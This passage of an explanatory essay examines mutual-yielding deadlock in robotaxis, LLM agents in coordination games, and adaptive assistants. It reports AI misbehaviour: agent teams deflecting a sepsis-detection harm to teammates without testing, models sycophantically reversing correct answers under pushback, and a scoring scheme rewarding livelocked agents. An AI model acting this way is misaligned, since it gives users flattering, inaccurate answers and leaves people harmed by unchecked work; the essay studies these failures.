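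*Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star, reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has nearly 4,000 cars on the road and sells about 500,000 trips a week. At that volume, long stand-offs could be very rare even if a hundred clips of them went viral each year. Five-second stand-offs could still be common, because few people would post a video of one.

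Outsiders also can't tell directly why a machine acted as it did, because companies hold the records of what their software detected and planned. Brown calls the cars' actual performance on the road a well-kept trade secret. Outsiders have to rely on the operator's explanation, if there is one, and on whether both parties visibly had room to go.

### The balancing cyclist

*A Cyclist's Encounter with an Indecisive Google Self-Driving Car* (Crowe, 2015) describes one of the earliest documented oscillations between a person and a driverless car, in the words of the cyclist, Gregg Tatum. Tatum was riding in Austin, Texas, and reached a four-way stop a fraction of a second after one of Google's test cars, so the car had the right of way. He waited in a track stand, balancing on his stationary bicycle to avoid unclipping his shoes from the pedals.

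The car didn't move for several seconds. When it inched forward, Tatum had to rock his handlebars to keep his balance, and the car stopped abruptly. He held still, and after several more seconds the car inched forward again, but it stopped when he shifted his weight. This happened three times, and the car still wasn't halfway through the intersection. The two people inside were laughing and typing. Eventually the car drove on.

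Brad Templeton, a consultant who had once worked with Google's team, guessed to The Robot Report that the car had mistaken Tatum's wobble for the behavior of an aggressive road user and waited for him. Tatum was giving way the whole time, so if Templeton was right, each was yielding to the other because the software misread Tatum's efforts to stay upright as an attempt to go. The oscillation was one-sided, since only the car kept changing its action. Tatum's account also suggests a feedback loop in which the car's movement prompted the wobble that stopped it. Tatum could probably have ended the loop by putting a foot on the ground.

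Google told the site that it couldn't look into the incident, so Templeton's explanation remains a guess. After the encounter, Tatum felt safer than he would have with a human driver.

### Two machines at one junction

Two robotaxis from the same company presumably run much the same software, which makes them good candidates for deadlock. ABC News' *Waymos locked in standoff after self-driving cars struggle to turn at intersection* (2026) shows the clearest case so far, in which two Waymos seem to block each other from turning at a junction in Miami Beach, Florida. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes the 21-second clip. Both cars sit motionless while traffic builds behind one of them, until one turns right.

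This was probably a deadlock from mutual yielding. The car that turned was evidently able to drive and had somewhere to go. But the clip begins after both cars had stopped, so it doesn't show what either was waiting for or whether someone at the company sent a signal that got one of them moving. Waymo did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions.

A better-known "standoff" was caused by a collision rather than by cars yielding to each other. KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) covers a video of three Waymos blocking a residential street on 6 December 2025. According to the company's explanation, reported in Lear Zhou's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (2025), two empty cars had touched at low speed during a multi-point turn on a congested dead-end street, and staff later drove them back to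 the depot. The third car had stopped because the other two were in its way.

Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, told Zhou that rigid rules can make several driverless cars hesitate when they meet. He may be right, and hesitation may have led to the bump, but the video shows only the aftermath.

Zhou also describes a clip from November 2024 in which two Waymos were stuck behind a delivery van. A third, coming the other way, had stopped while passing the van, with a fourth behind it. If neither side could get through unless the other reversed, waiting would not have helped, and the situation was closer to a resource deadlock, in which each side occupies the piece of road that the other needs.

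### Breakdowns that look like courtesy

Most of the better-documented blockages had causes other than yielding. The Washington Times (2024) reported that in April 2024, seven Waymos returning to the depot in San Francisco came to a road closure. The only way round was the freeway, which the company was not licensed to use without a human driver. The cars pulled away from the closure and stopped, blocking several other drivers. Waymo said it had cleared the road within 30 minutes.

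The largest case occurred during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Fortune (2025) described Waymos halting at traffic lights that had gone dark, with some cars in the middle of the intersection. The Star reported that nearly 1,600 cars were stopped for at least two minutes, but Fortune (2026) put Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000.

Mutual yielding doesn't seem to explain why the Waymos stood still during the power cut, because some didn't move even as human drivers swerved round them. It could still happen at a dead signal, because Waymo designs its cars to treat one as a four-way stop, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Drivers at a four-way stop have to work out whose turn it is, and a crowd of very cautious cars might never do so. Two days after the power cut began, Waymo had not explained why the cars stayed put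 for so long.

In a video from Atlanta that the Miami Herald described, three Waymos stopped at the white line under a broken traffic light that was flashing red and blocked all traffic in one direction. They were facing the same way, so they can't have been letting each other through.

Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reports that a Waymo blocked a street while an ambulance tried to pass. The car inched forward, and a police officer got out to talk to the company through the car's speaker. The car took at least another minute to drive away. The ambulance crew were trying to get through, not offering to wait, so the case differs from the Google car's encounter with Tatum, even though the inching might look similar.

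The reported problems with delivery robots also look more like breakdowns than mutual yielding. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) cites a 2025 KTLA news report about a delivery cart that blocked a fire truck at a Hollywood intersection. Brown and colleagues mention a study of delivery robots in Tallinn in which robots got stuck in snow until passers-by helped them.

### More assertive cars

Operators have long known that a driverless car can yield too much. Templeton said that Google's engineers programmed special behaviour for four-way stops quite early in the project. A car that never advances while anyone else is there waits too long at a busy junction because other drivers take its turn, so the engineers had to make the car a little more assertive.

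Shortly after Tatum's story appeared, the project's principal engineer, Dmitri Dolgov, said that the company was working to make its cars "more aggressive", according to road.cc's *Waymo self-driving car lets cyclists pull out*. Brant, in *Google*, reports that the company also watched cyclists on roads and a private test track and taught the software to recognise some common riding behaviours. This is a more direct remedy for a misread track stand, since a car that was only more aggressive might also push past a cyclist who really was setting off.

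Waymo, formerly the Google project, has since made its cars more assertive. Bindley (2025) recalls in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that a Waymo used to wait if another driver pulled up to a stop sign at the same time. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, said that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that Waymo couldn't have expanded in San Francisco without the change. The cars will now, for example, cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck.

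Going first is a good way to break a tie with someone who is waiting, but it works less well against a driver or another Waymo that has also become more assertive, because then both start. Bindley's evidence of improvement comes mainly from passengers, such as a woman who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos and was now willing to take them downtown. Only counts of stand-offs before and after the change would show whether there were fewer.

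Some people preferred the way the cars used to drive. A pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo caught him off guard by starting to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of the car. Police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, but there was no driver to cite. Waymo points to its safety record, which at the time showed 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers have. That record is a strong answer to the charge that the cars are dangerous, but it doesn't show whether a person in front of one can tell what it is about to do.

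Tesla's driver-assistance software used to roll slowly through stop signs, which is illegal but common among human drivers, until the US road-safety regulator stepped in. Users interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) complained that the car now sat at stop signs for too long. One reported often taking over at busy intersections because the car hesitated so much.

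Another remedy is to have a remote operator break the tie. Axios reported in 2025 that Waymo's remote operators don't drive the car but can signal the safest action to it, and the car typically proceeds. This should work well for a yielding deadlock, where one signal is enough, but someone has to notice the problem first. In the New York Times article that The Star republished, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said that the cars often don't recognise that they are in trouble and so don't ask for help. A yielding deadlock may be especially hard to recognise, since waiting for other road users is an ordinary part of driving.

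Remote help can also fail when many cars need it or the streets are full. For San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, Waymo posted an employee in the city's emergency centre and had a team that could take manual control of stuck cars. Stalled Waymos still blocked traffic, some ran out of battery, and tow trucks couldn't reach them. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, had complained that March that police and other responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis, according to Fortune. Waymo had by then updated its software in response to the power cut.

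Regulators have recently also dealt with cars that go when they should stop. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide* reports federal concern that faulty software may let Waymos pass stopped school buses. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that in November 2026, California banned the company's cars from its freeways and Waymo issued a recall over closed freeway lanes and intersections under manual control. It isn't clear whether the more assertive driving contributed to these problems.

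One incident that month shows why it is hard to set the right level of assertiveness. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a Waymo that approached a line of traffic the California Highway Patrol was holding back while it cleared debris. The car edged toward an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, and the officers closed the gap. Unlike the people in the airport queue, who had opened a gap to let the robot through, the officers never meant to let the Waymo pass. Software that detects only an opening and stationary figures beside it could easily confuse the two situations.

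## Experiments with language-model agents that must coordinate

Researchers can rerun an encounter between language models, which nobody outside Waymo can do with the two cars at the junction in Miami Beach. They can describe a situation to two copies of the same model, ask each what it would do, and repeat this hundreds of times. In these experiments, each copy is an agent, meaning that its answers become moves in a game or steps in a task.

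Copies of one model are alike in the way that got Siebinga's identical walkers stuck. They learned from the same text, so they tend to reach the same answer when given the same description. Their answers can still differ because models choose their words partly at random, but researchers can turn this randomness down. The similarity helps when the copies need to match. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes coordination games, which reward matching answers, from "coordinated divergence" games, which reward a player for answering differently from the other. Ana and Ben's corridor is a divergence game. If two copies play it and choose at the same moment, each predicts the other by the same reasoning and then makes the same adjustment.

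### Reasoning to the same depth

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a game with the corridor's structure. In each round, two agents choose A or B at the same time. They get 5 points each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. A game lasts 15 rounds, so the highest score is 75. All the agents ran on LLaMA-3.3-70B with its randomness set near zero, and every game began as if both had just chosen the same option.

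The researchers fixed each agent's depth, or how many steps it reasoned. Suppose both agents have just chosen A. A depth-0 agent responds to the other's last move, so it switches to B. A depth-1 agent expects the other to switch, so it stays with A. A depth-2 agent expects the other to stay, so it switches to B.

The agents also played a game on a small grid, where they had 30 moves to reach their own goals. One had to step away from its goal briefly to let the other past.

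| Depths of the two agents | Points in the choosing game, out of 75 | Average moves on the grid, limit 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 30 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 30 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 7.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 7.5 |

The depth-of-reasoning model predicts this pattern for people at a doorway, where two people get through only if their depths differ by an odd number. (Mu and colleagues confusingly call agents one step apart "aligned", even though their depths are unequal.) Two depth-1 agents deadlocked, each keeping its choice because it expected the other to change. When the agents could see a running count of each other's choices, the other failing pairs mostly oscillated, switching back and forth in step.

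A score of 0 is much worse than guessing. Two agents that tossed coins until their choices differed, and then kept those choices, would lose about one round on average and score about 70.

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's depth from past moves and adapts to it. With partners of a fixed depth, it scored at least 70 on average. One version always used whichever estimate had been most accurate so far, so two copies of it revised their estimates in the same way at the same time and scored 0. A second version picked among the estimates at random, favouring the accurate ones, and two copies of it averaged 68. The coin-tossers would get about the same score, so the gain over the first version probably came from the randomness rather than from a better understanding of the partner.

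The clash is also less severe when there are more ways to succeed. When the researchers added a third option and increased the randomness, pairs of equal depth that could see only the last round scored between 41 and 59. They made both changes at once, so it isn't clear which helped more. They also set the depth of reasoning, and without that constraint a model may not reason to the same depth every time.

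### Whose favourite to choose

The best-known test of coordination between language models uses a game that economists call Battle of the Sexes. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other prefers ballet. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the player whose favourite they both choose gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

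If both players yield, they do badly because each goes alone to the other's favourite event. They get the same payoff if both insist. People who play repeatedly often solve this problem by taking turns, so the researchers programmed a simple partner that alternated between football and ballet, starting with the other player's favourite.

GPT-4, the strongest of the five models tested, chose its own favourite in all ten rounds and so matched this partner only half the time. It failed by yielding too little, rather than too much. It could still recognise the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move, it was right from the fifth round on, and it was right from the third when it observed the same game between two other players.

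Asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own raised how often the two matched from 50% to 80%. Prediction also helped when Akata and colleagues had 195 people play ten rounds with GPT-4. Those whose opponent made a prediction first coordinated more often and scored more. Prediction worked here because only one side had to change. Mu's depth-1 agents also predicted their partners' moves before choosing their own, but two of them playing together never scored a point.

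Newer models coordinate better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet approached perfect coordination by the end of a repeated Battle of the Sexes and GPT-4o reached a moderate level, but Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had models play copies of themselves in seven kinds of game and compared their joint scores with what an equilibrium would give them. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat that benchmark in nearly every game. On a scale where 1 is the best joint outcome, Gemini scored 1 in five of the seven games, while GPT-5.6 scored only 0.47 to 0.60 in three of them, including Battle of the Sexes.

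Both models also did well at Chicken, where most of the smaller models scored near zero. This is weaker evidence that copies can take different roles, because Chicken gives a tolerable result when both players yield. Two copies that always yielded might score well there and still get stuck at a doorway.

### Five philosophers and five forks

Computer scientists have used the dining philosophers problem since the 1960s to study programs that share resources. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their right, each waits for a second fork and nobody eats. As in the corridor, similar parties get stuck by doing the same sensible thing at once, although this is a resource deadlock rather than a failure caused by yielding.

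In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) put five copies of a model around such a table. At each step an agent could take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it held, or wait. In one condition all five acted at once, and in the other they acted in turn and could see what had changed. The researchers ran 20 or 30 games per model in each condition and also tested agents that chose at random.

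| Model | Deadlocked, acting at once | Deadlocked, acting in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Random choice | 13% | 0% |

When the agents acted at the same time, no model deadlocked less often than random choice, though GPT-5.2's difference from random could be due to chance. Acting in turn solved the problem for three of the five models. People also benefit from seeing a move before it is final. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes an experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone in which two players had to choose different rewards, one larger than the other. The players learned to take turns at the larger reward much more often when they could watch each other approach before either committed.

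Claude Opus 4.5 agents deadlocked even when they acted in turn, mostly by waiting. Waits made up about 36% of their actions in the deadlocked games, compared with 11% of Gemini's in games that went well. The waiting agents were not yielding, although their behaviour looks like excessive courtesy, because they held on to forks their neighbours needed.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the instructions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had deadlocked most when agents acted simultaneously. Under a rule based on seat numbers, even-numbered philosophers took the right fork first and odd-numbered ones took the left, and none of the 20 games deadlocked. At a table of five, this rule makes two pairs of neighbours reach first for the fork they share. One philosopher in each pair gets nothing, so all five can't end up holding one fork each. Telling the agents to occasionally wait a turn or two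 also eliminated deadlock, but the group ate 0.28 meals per step, compared with 0.73 under the seat rule.

A third instruction, to think about what neighbours would do and to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab at once, cut deadlock from 90% to 5%. The advice to consider waiting may have helped more than the thinking, and copies that follow it at slightly different moments no longer act alike. If so, the result may not conflict with Mu's finding that equally deep reasoners clash.

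Later models have not clearly overcome the problem. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had agents act one at a time for five rounds, in an order shuffled every round. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of 30 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. The rules differed from those of the earlier test, so GPT-5.4 isn't necessarily worse than GPT-5.2. Still, the results show that taking turns doesn't guarantee that agents will avoid deadlock, because it helps only agents that respond to what they see. If each philosopher simply takes the right fork on its turn, all five hold one fork by the end of the round, as they would if they had moved together.

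Another model in that test, Mistral-Small 24B, deadlocked in just 17% of games, but its agents never ate a meal. Only 6% of their actions were "think", which does nothing, so they were mostly active without making progress. This resembles livelock, although the figures don't show whether the agents were putting forks down for one another. The scoring system gave a large bonus for avoiding deadlock, and Mistral scored 0.83, nearly as high as Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.87 and whose agents did eat. Training or selecting agents with a score like this could reward a group that makes no progress.

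### Talking before acting

In the *DPBench* tests, letting agents discuss their plans in one round of messages before each action made almost no difference, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still deadlocked in 87% of games. With three rounds it never deadlocked in 20 games, and with five it deadlocked once. Letting the agents remember the last few steps, without messages, had no detectable effect.

One round probably fails because the agents all write at the same time, so their plans can clash as Ana and Ben's announcements did, and then they have to act. With another round, they could at least find out whether they had all changed their plans in the same way.

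Two identical agents in identical positions would keep sending identical messages, however many rounds they had. But the philosophers had different names and neighbours, and the model's wording is partly random, so eventually one message differs from the rest and the others can plan around it. The messages can help without being fully reliable. With three rounds, agents did what they had said they would do 76% of the time. This required four to five times as many calls to the model.

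The agents sent all these messages simultaneously, so the experiment doesn't show whether one agent speaking first would have been enough. In principle it should be, just as Schelling's parachutist with the broken receiver can announce where he is waiting and leave his partner, who can't negotiate with him, to make the walk.

Communication can make coordination worse. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that messages consistently helped models cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. In Battle of the Sexes, messages tended to reduce cooperation, although results varied a lot between models and languages. A possible reason is that the prisoner's dilemma turns out well if both players promise to cooperate and do so, but in Battle of the Sexes, players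 who both promise to go along with the other's favourite and keep their word end up in different places.

### Failing to stop and failing to decide

Agents that talk to each other can also get stuck in the conversation. Suppose two agents have agreed which of them will write each half of a document. They may then keep exchanging thanks and good wishes because each message seems to need a reply. They have already divided the work but have no way to end the conversation. If instead each tells the other "you choose", they are deadlocked, because neither half has been assigned.

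Agents that keep exchanging goodbyes can sound as polite as agents that keep offering to defer to each other. A cap on the number of messages ends both exchanges, and the goodbyes do no harm beyond the wasted messages. When the cap ends the offers to defer, however, the choice is still open, and someone has to make it by a rule or at random.

The software that runs the agents can encourage both oscillation and deadlock. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used a system in which each message wakes its recipient, and a run ends when no agent has anything left to respond to or when time runs out. If two agents answer every message, the run continues until time runs out. The study excluded runs that timed out, so its results can't show whether this happened. None of the game experiments measured how often agents oscillate or deadlock.

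### Leaving the problem to a teammate

Srinivasan and colleagues measured a less obvious kind of deference, in which each agent does its own part and leaves the shared problem to the others. They built on work by Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who found in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams of AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but followed the standards their developers had trained into them less closely.

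In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Either one agent wrote the whole program, or a manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

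With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of the sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. The gap evidently doesn't consistently grow or shrink as models become more capable.

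The researchers had another model read the transcripts to see what had gone wrong. Teams of Mythos Preview agents ran the finished sepsis program on real data less often than single agents did, noticed the missed patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix the problem when they noticed it. Some agents deflected, which the researchers counted only when an agent acknowledged that the harm needed fixing and said that a particular other agent or role should fix it.

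Across all five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team did. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, seen the harm and tried to fix it. The researchers did not control these behaviours experimentally, so the association does not prove that they caused the difference. In the news task, the same three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and even that could have been chance.

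Among the remedies tested, a group chat helped Mythos Preview a lot but not Opus 4.6. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Making one coder the safety lead, with permission to change anyone's files, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 points, about as much as replacing the team with a single agent. In the news task, the lead added only 1.5 points. Combining a lead with a written safety specification was more dependable, adding 32 points in the sepsis task and 8.5 in the news task.

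If everyone is responsible, each agent can still reasonably expect another to act. Naming one of them breaks this symmetry, but a difference in roles wasn't sufficient by itself. The researchers also tried having coders report safety concerns to the manager, who would decide what to do, and that did not close the gap. This arrangement depends on somebody finding the problem, and the coders were not looking for it.

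In feedback terms, such a team is like Ana and Ben when each leaves the gap in their writing styles for the other to close. But it only partly resembles a mutual yielding failure. The agents were mostly keeping to their assigned tasks, which Srinivasan and colleagues point out is often sensible, and there is little sign that they were trying to accommodate one another. They also finished and delivered a program, so anyone waiting for the result would not have seen a stall. And because the two goals conflicted, a safer program would have cost more, whereas Ana and Ben can get past each other without giving anything up.

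## AI assistants that adapt to users who adapt to them

The agents in those teams were copies of one another. An assistant usually works with a person, and only the person knows the goal. The assistant has to infer the goal from what the person says and chooses, while the person adjusts to what the assistant seems able or likely to do.

### What a polite remark reveals

Suppose Ana's assistant treats it as equally likely that she wants short answers or long ones. It gives her a short answer, and she says that short is fine. The assistant assumes that 90% of people who want short answers would say this, as would 10% of people who want long ones. Her remark is nine times as likely if she wants short answers, so the odds that she does move from 1:1 to 9:1. A second such remark moves them to 81:1, which makes the assistant about 99% sure that she wants short answers.

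But people often say that something is fine out of politeness. If 60% of those who want long answers would say it, each remark multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and after two remarks the right figure is 69%. Even that figure assumes the remarks are independent evidence. If the same people are polite every time, the second remark adds no evidence.

| Times Ana says short is fine | Assistant's confidence, ignoring politeness | Right figure, if politeness varies from remark to remark | Right figure, if the same people are always polite |
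|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 99% | 69% | 60% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 88% | 60% |

These figures are invented, and a language model doesn't normally do this calculation. But any system that learns from what people say relies on an assumption about why they say it, and if that assumption ignores politeness, the system will be too confident.

Choices can mislead in the same way. Ana may accept a draft because fixing it would take too long, or stop asking broad questions because the answers have been short. Her choices would then suggest a preference for short answers that the assistant's behaviour helped to create. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* describes people who start with a wrong idea of what a robot can do and partly adapt to it as they learn more. In this model, the robot can choose actions that reveal its capabilities. An assistant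 could similarly give Ana one long answer to compare with the short ones.

### When only one player knows the goal

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modeled this kind of situation as a game, now often called an assistance game. A person and a robot act together and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the person knows at first. In older methods, a machine inferred someone's goal by watching them act alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as they would alone is not the person's best strategy when the machine is going to help.

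*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that the person has an incentive to teach the robot through their actions, because the robot then becomes more helpful. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a faster way to solve these games, which let them study larger ones. In the solutions, the person teaches, the robot interprets the person's actions as teaching, and the person gets more of what they want.

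In an assistance game, both players want the person's goal met, so Ana would lower her own reward if she politely said that short answers were fine when she wanted long ones. Real users do this anyway, perhaps to avoid seeming demanding or because they assume the assistant knows best.

The machine may also be wrong about whether the person is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to learn from one walk whether it may cross the grass. A person who just wants to get to the other side is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement if grass is allowed, and takes the pavement if it isn't. If the robot takes choices literally, starts undecided and sees the person on the pavement, it should lower the probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A robot that expects teaching concludes that grass is forbidden, because a teacher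 would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed. That conclusion is too strong if the person was only taking a walk.

A literal robot learns less than it could from a person who is teaching. Milli and Dragan prove that, whatever the task, this mismatch is never worse than the reverse, where the robot expects teaching but the person isn't teaching. Someone who isn't teaching does at least as well with a literal robot as with one that expects teaching, because the literal robot is by definition the best partner for that person. And with a literal robot, someone who teaches does at least as well as someone who doesn't, since otherwise it wouldn't count as teaching.

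Milli and Dragan checked this against data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. Each of three colours could be safe or lose the player points, giving eight possible combinations. Some participants played only for their own points. Others knew that another person would learn from their route and that they would get that person's points as a bonus. Milli and Dragan then had simulated robots infer the safe colours from the recorded routes.

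The robot that expected teaching did worst with people playing for themselves, as predicted. More surprisingly, it did no better than the literal robot with people trying to teach. One reason is that only 70% of those people fitted the teacher model better than the non-teacher model. In simulations, including the same share of non-teachers lowered the robot's accuracy by about ten points. That drop was too small to explain the result, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways.

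A more accurate model of people's behaviour didn't help. Milli and Dragan prove that a model that better predicts what people do can be worse for inferring what they want. So tuning an assistant to predict Ana's next click could make it worse at working out her goal.

This is a good argument against assuming that users are clever teachers, but it doesn't show that an assistant can safely take polite users literally. A teacher acts so that a literal robot learns more, but Ana's "short is fine" teaches a literal assistant something false. The assistant became 99% sure because it took her at her word. Discounting politeness can also go wrong, because a user who really wants short answers would have to keep saying so.

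### Hunting

Benyon and Murray, in *Applying user modelling to human-computer interaction design*, describe a problem with mutual adaptation called "hunting", which they trace to papers from 1982 and 1987. It occurs when software changes its interface to suit the user just as the user has adapted to the old one, so the user has to learn the interface again.

Suppose a menu moves the commands Ana uses most to the top. By the time it promotes "Export" from fifth place, she has learned to click fifth place without looking. She now clicks a different command by mistake, and the menu may count that click as a sign of what she wants. Benyon and Murray raise hunting as a possible drawback of adaptive systems but report no measurements of it.

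In two laboratory tasks, people and adaptive machines settled into stable behaviour instead of continually readjusting to each other. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, 20 people moved their wrists with help from a robot that kept estimating how much they minded the effort. In one representative participant's trials, the estimate levelled off after about 20 seconds. In experiments by Chasnov and colleagues, people moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as small as possible, while a hidden machine with its own aim also affected the bar. Their behaviour settled close to what game theory predicted.

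Both tasks gave people quick, continuous feedback through a screen or their own muscles. Ana gets no such feedback from an assistant that changes its tone from week to week. Feedback theory suggests that delay makes chasing more likely, but applying the theory to assistants is an argument by analogy that neither experiment tested.

Oscillation is less likely in an ordinary chat because the user and the assistant take turns. They are more likely to swap positions if both edit a document at once, as in the example of British and American spelling. Assistants that work unattended or update a profile of the user between sessions bring back the simultaneous moves and late information that cause oscillation in corridors.

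### When the user expresses doubt

Taking turns helps less if one party treats every remark as a request to switch. Suppose Ana asks "Are you sure?" because she wants to know, but the assistant takes the question as a rejection and reverses its answer. The reversal gives her a better reason for doubt, so she asks again. If the assistant reverses its answer each time she asks, the two can oscillate even though they are taking turns.

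Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured the assistant's half of this loop by replaying conversations with eleven models about 760,000 times. In one test, a model judged whether someone's action in each of 240 short moral stories was wrong or acceptable, and then a user pushed back. They compared each conversation with an identical one without the pushback, because models sometimes change their answer when asked again even if nobody objects. The table shows how much pushback increased the rate of reversals, in percentage points.

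| Model | User states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User expresses mild doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

How easily a model gave in to an opinion was almost unrelated to how easily it gave in to doubt. One model, Claude Opus 5, did not give in to either. The others gave in nearly 40 percentage points more often on stories where their own repeated answers had been split. Answers to questions of taste are often split in this way, so an assistant may be most likely to yield on matters where Ana also has the least reason to insist.

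On factual questions, whether the user names an alternative answer seems to matter a lot. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that naming one made three small open models adopt the user's answer 14 to 50 percentage points more often than doubt alone. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that for short factual answers, almost all of the effect comes from the alternative itself rather than the disagreement. In the moral stories, however, doubt alone moved Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 more than a named alternative did. In a 2023 experiment that Gupta and colleagues cite, a bare "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers on average across ten models.

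A model sometimes reverses its answer because it has rechecked its work, rather than because it is deferring to the user. Huang and Zhang also gave six models arithmetic problems with known answers. When challenged, Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation, and when it did, 85% to 94% of its replies ended on the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 often reversed without showing any work, and under an opposing opinion it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. A count of reversals would not distinguish Sonnet's rechecking from Haiku's deference.

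Testing whether a model oscillates requires challenging it repeatedly. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine reasoning models factual questions and followed each correct answer with eight challenges in random order. Some challenges suggested a wrong answer, and others expressed doubt, claimed expertise or were rude. Li and colleagues classed a model as oscillating if it changed between right and wrong at least three times. They counted separately the cases in which a model gave way, recovered and then gave way for good. The percentages below are calculated from their counts and include these separate cases under "ended wrong".

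| Model | Never changed | Gave way, then recovered | Oscillated | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 48% | 26% | 14% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 19% | 9% | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 4% | 1% | 1% |

Oscillation occurs in some models and is rare in others, and average accuracy can hide it. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, challenged older and smaller models nine times in a row. They described the results with the probability that a right answer becomes wrong at the next turn and the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. If these were 10% and 5%, accuracy would settle at 5/(10 + 5), or 33%, but about 7% of the answers would still change at every turn. When Gemini 1.5 Flash was repeatedly asked "Are you sure?" on a set of mathematics problems, its accuracy started at 41% and was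 falling toward 26%.

These experiments show how models respond to pushback, but not how people and models respond to each other. The users were scripts, which can't lose confidence when the model changes its answer or give up a view to be agreeable. *SPINE* (2026) comes a little closer by generating each challenge in response to the model's last reply, in conversations of up to 25 turns. But it tests the model under sustained pressure, whereas in a mutual yielding failure the user would also yield.

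### Drifting to one side

Mutual adaptation can also settle on an outcome that favours one party. In the third experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine kept testing slightly different rules for responding to the person and moved toward whichever scored better on its own objective. Over repeated trials, 20 people ended up close to the machine's best result, which was worse for them, although each was still doing the best they could with the bar they saw. An assistant isn't supposed to have an objective of its own, as this machine did, but the same thing could happen if a company trained an assistant to maximise the time people spend using it.

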